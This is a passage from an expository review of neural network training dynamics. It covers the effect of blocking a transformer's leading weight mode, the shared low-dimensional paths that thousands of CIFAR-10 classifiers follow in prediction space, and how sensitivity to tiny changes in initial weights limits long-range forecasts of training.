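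Honarvar also tested whether learning depends on the leading modes. In an induction task, a transformer with 13,472 weights normally reached 96% accuracy on new sequences after 7,000 steps. Restarting from the same initial weights and blocking movement along the leading mode reduced accuracy to 30%. Blocking another mode with similar movement but less effect on the output left accuracy at 89%. The leading mode therefore mattered for learning, at least within the 10,000 steps tested.

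This analysis does not predict training beyond the recorded window. The modes come from the complete run, the amplitudes are measured, and no equation describes how the amplitudes change. Honarvar left for future work whether modes estimated early in training can predict later behaviour, and did not test whether the same modes recur in other runs. The suppression experiment also used modes from a completed run with the same start. Prediction would require fitting the modes and an equation for their amplitudes to the beginning of a run, then forecasting the rest.

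### A shared path in prediction space

Networks with different architectures have different weights, so their paths in weight space cannot be compared directly. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared their predictions instead. For each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a classifier assigns probabilities to ten classes. Together, these probabilities form a point in a 450,000-dimensional space, whatever the architecture. If two networks give class c the probabilities p(c) and q(c), the distance between them is

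−ln Σ √(p(c)q(c)),

where the sum runs over the classes and the result is averaged over the images.

Mao and colleagues trained networks in 2,296 configurations, which differed in architecture, optimizer, batch size, data augmentation, random initialization and other settings. They saved each network about 70 times, giving 151,407 models. Three dimensions preserved 76% of the structure in the distances between these models, by a measure similar to explained variance, and 50 dimensions preserved 98%. On test images, three dimensions preserved 63%.

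These figures are much stronger evidence than finding a few large components in a single run. If 2,296 independent random walks started from the same point, each would move in its own directions, and three dimensions would capture less than 0.1% by the same measure. Some of the agreement is unavoidable, because networks start with nearly equal probabilities for all classes and successful ones end near the correct labels. But the shortest path between these points would improve the predictions for all images at the same rate, and the networks deviated from it in similar ways, perhaps because they learned easy images first.

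Training paths were also low-dimensional on synthetic data whose inputs varied equally in all directions, so the structure of natural images cannot be the whole explanation either. Mao and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the structure of typical data and partly to the shared starting point in prediction space.

Architecture was the main source of differences between the paths, followed by the optimizer and batch size. The similarity did not extend to the weights. When Mao and colleagues combined runs of one configuration with different random starts, the share of weight variance in the top few components fell in proportion to the number of starts. Each run therefore seems to reach similar predictions through its own directions in weight space.

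Networks can follow the same path at different speeds, so a shared path alone is not a law of motion. Mao and colleagues compared runs at equal progress towards the correct labels, not at equal training times. They found that a large residual network followed a similar path to a small one but moved further along it in the same number of updates. The outputs of the four-weight network in settings A and B also follow the same line at different speeds, so position on that line does not form a closed system. Giving each network its own rate constant might fix this, but Mao and colleagues did not fit such a model.

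### Sensitivity to the starting weights

Even an exact law of motion may be of little use for long-range prediction. Full-batch gradient descent is deterministic, so the starting weights fix the whole run. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026) examines how much a tiny error in those weights affects the run.

One study trained a network with 64 hidden tanh units and about 50,000 weights on MNIST, then repeated each run after changing every initial weight by a random amount of at most 10⁻⁸. Whether the runs separated depended on the learning rate. At a rate of 10, the gap between them grew exponentially for about 30 passes through the data and then levelled off. Nearly all random starts became sensitive to these changes at a rate of about 7.5. The network also reached 90% accuracy fastest at that rate, so the sensitivity was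 not just a symptom of failed training.

Jiménez-González and colleagues then reduced each run to a single number z that changes over time. To get z, they calculated the distances between all saved copies of the weights and placed the copies on a line, preserving these distances as well as possible. The values of z for two nearly identical runs also separated exponentially, and z reproduced how sensitivity depended on the learning rate. The time when this separation stopped growing correlated at 0.69 with the time when the runs' test accuracies stopped moving together.

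This makes z useful for detecting sensitivity, but z is not a closed system, because calculating it requires the recorded run. At the largest learning rates, z also rises and falls irregularly. A smooth equation of the form dz/dt = f(z) cannot reproduce this, because its solutions can only rise, fall or stay constant throughout a run.

The practical consequence follows from the exponential growth. If an initial error δ grows like δe^(λt), it reaches a tolerance ε after a time of

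(1/λ) ln(ε/δ).

Suppose errors grow tenfold every five passes through the data. An initial error of 10⁻⁸ then reaches 0.01 after 30 passes. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by only 15 passes. The same limit applies to better equations, because any error they introduce also grows.

A reduced model also leaves out details of the starting weights, which can make two runs diverge even if their reduced variables start equal. In the product network, an error that grew during the plateau disappeared when both outputs reached the target. Here the separation persists, and the runs can settle in different places.

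This limits prediction more for some variables and learning rates than for others. Two runs with very different weights can have almost the same accuracy, so a model of accuracy might remain useful after a model of the weights has failed. When Jiménez-González and colleagues slightly perturbed one starting point, the final values of z stayed within a narrow range at learning rates below about 7.5. They tested only this network with full-batch training, so the result does not show how common such sensitivity is with stochastic gradient descent or other architectures.

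Runs that are individually unpredictable may still follow a statistical pattern. At a learning rate of 10, Jiménez-González and colleagues made 250 slightly perturbed copies of each of ten starting points and measured the gaps between neighbouring final values of z. The typical gap differed between starting points, but after they divided the gaps by their average, all ten distributions were statistically compatible. A reduced model might therefore predict the spread of possible end states even when it cannot predict where a particular run will end.
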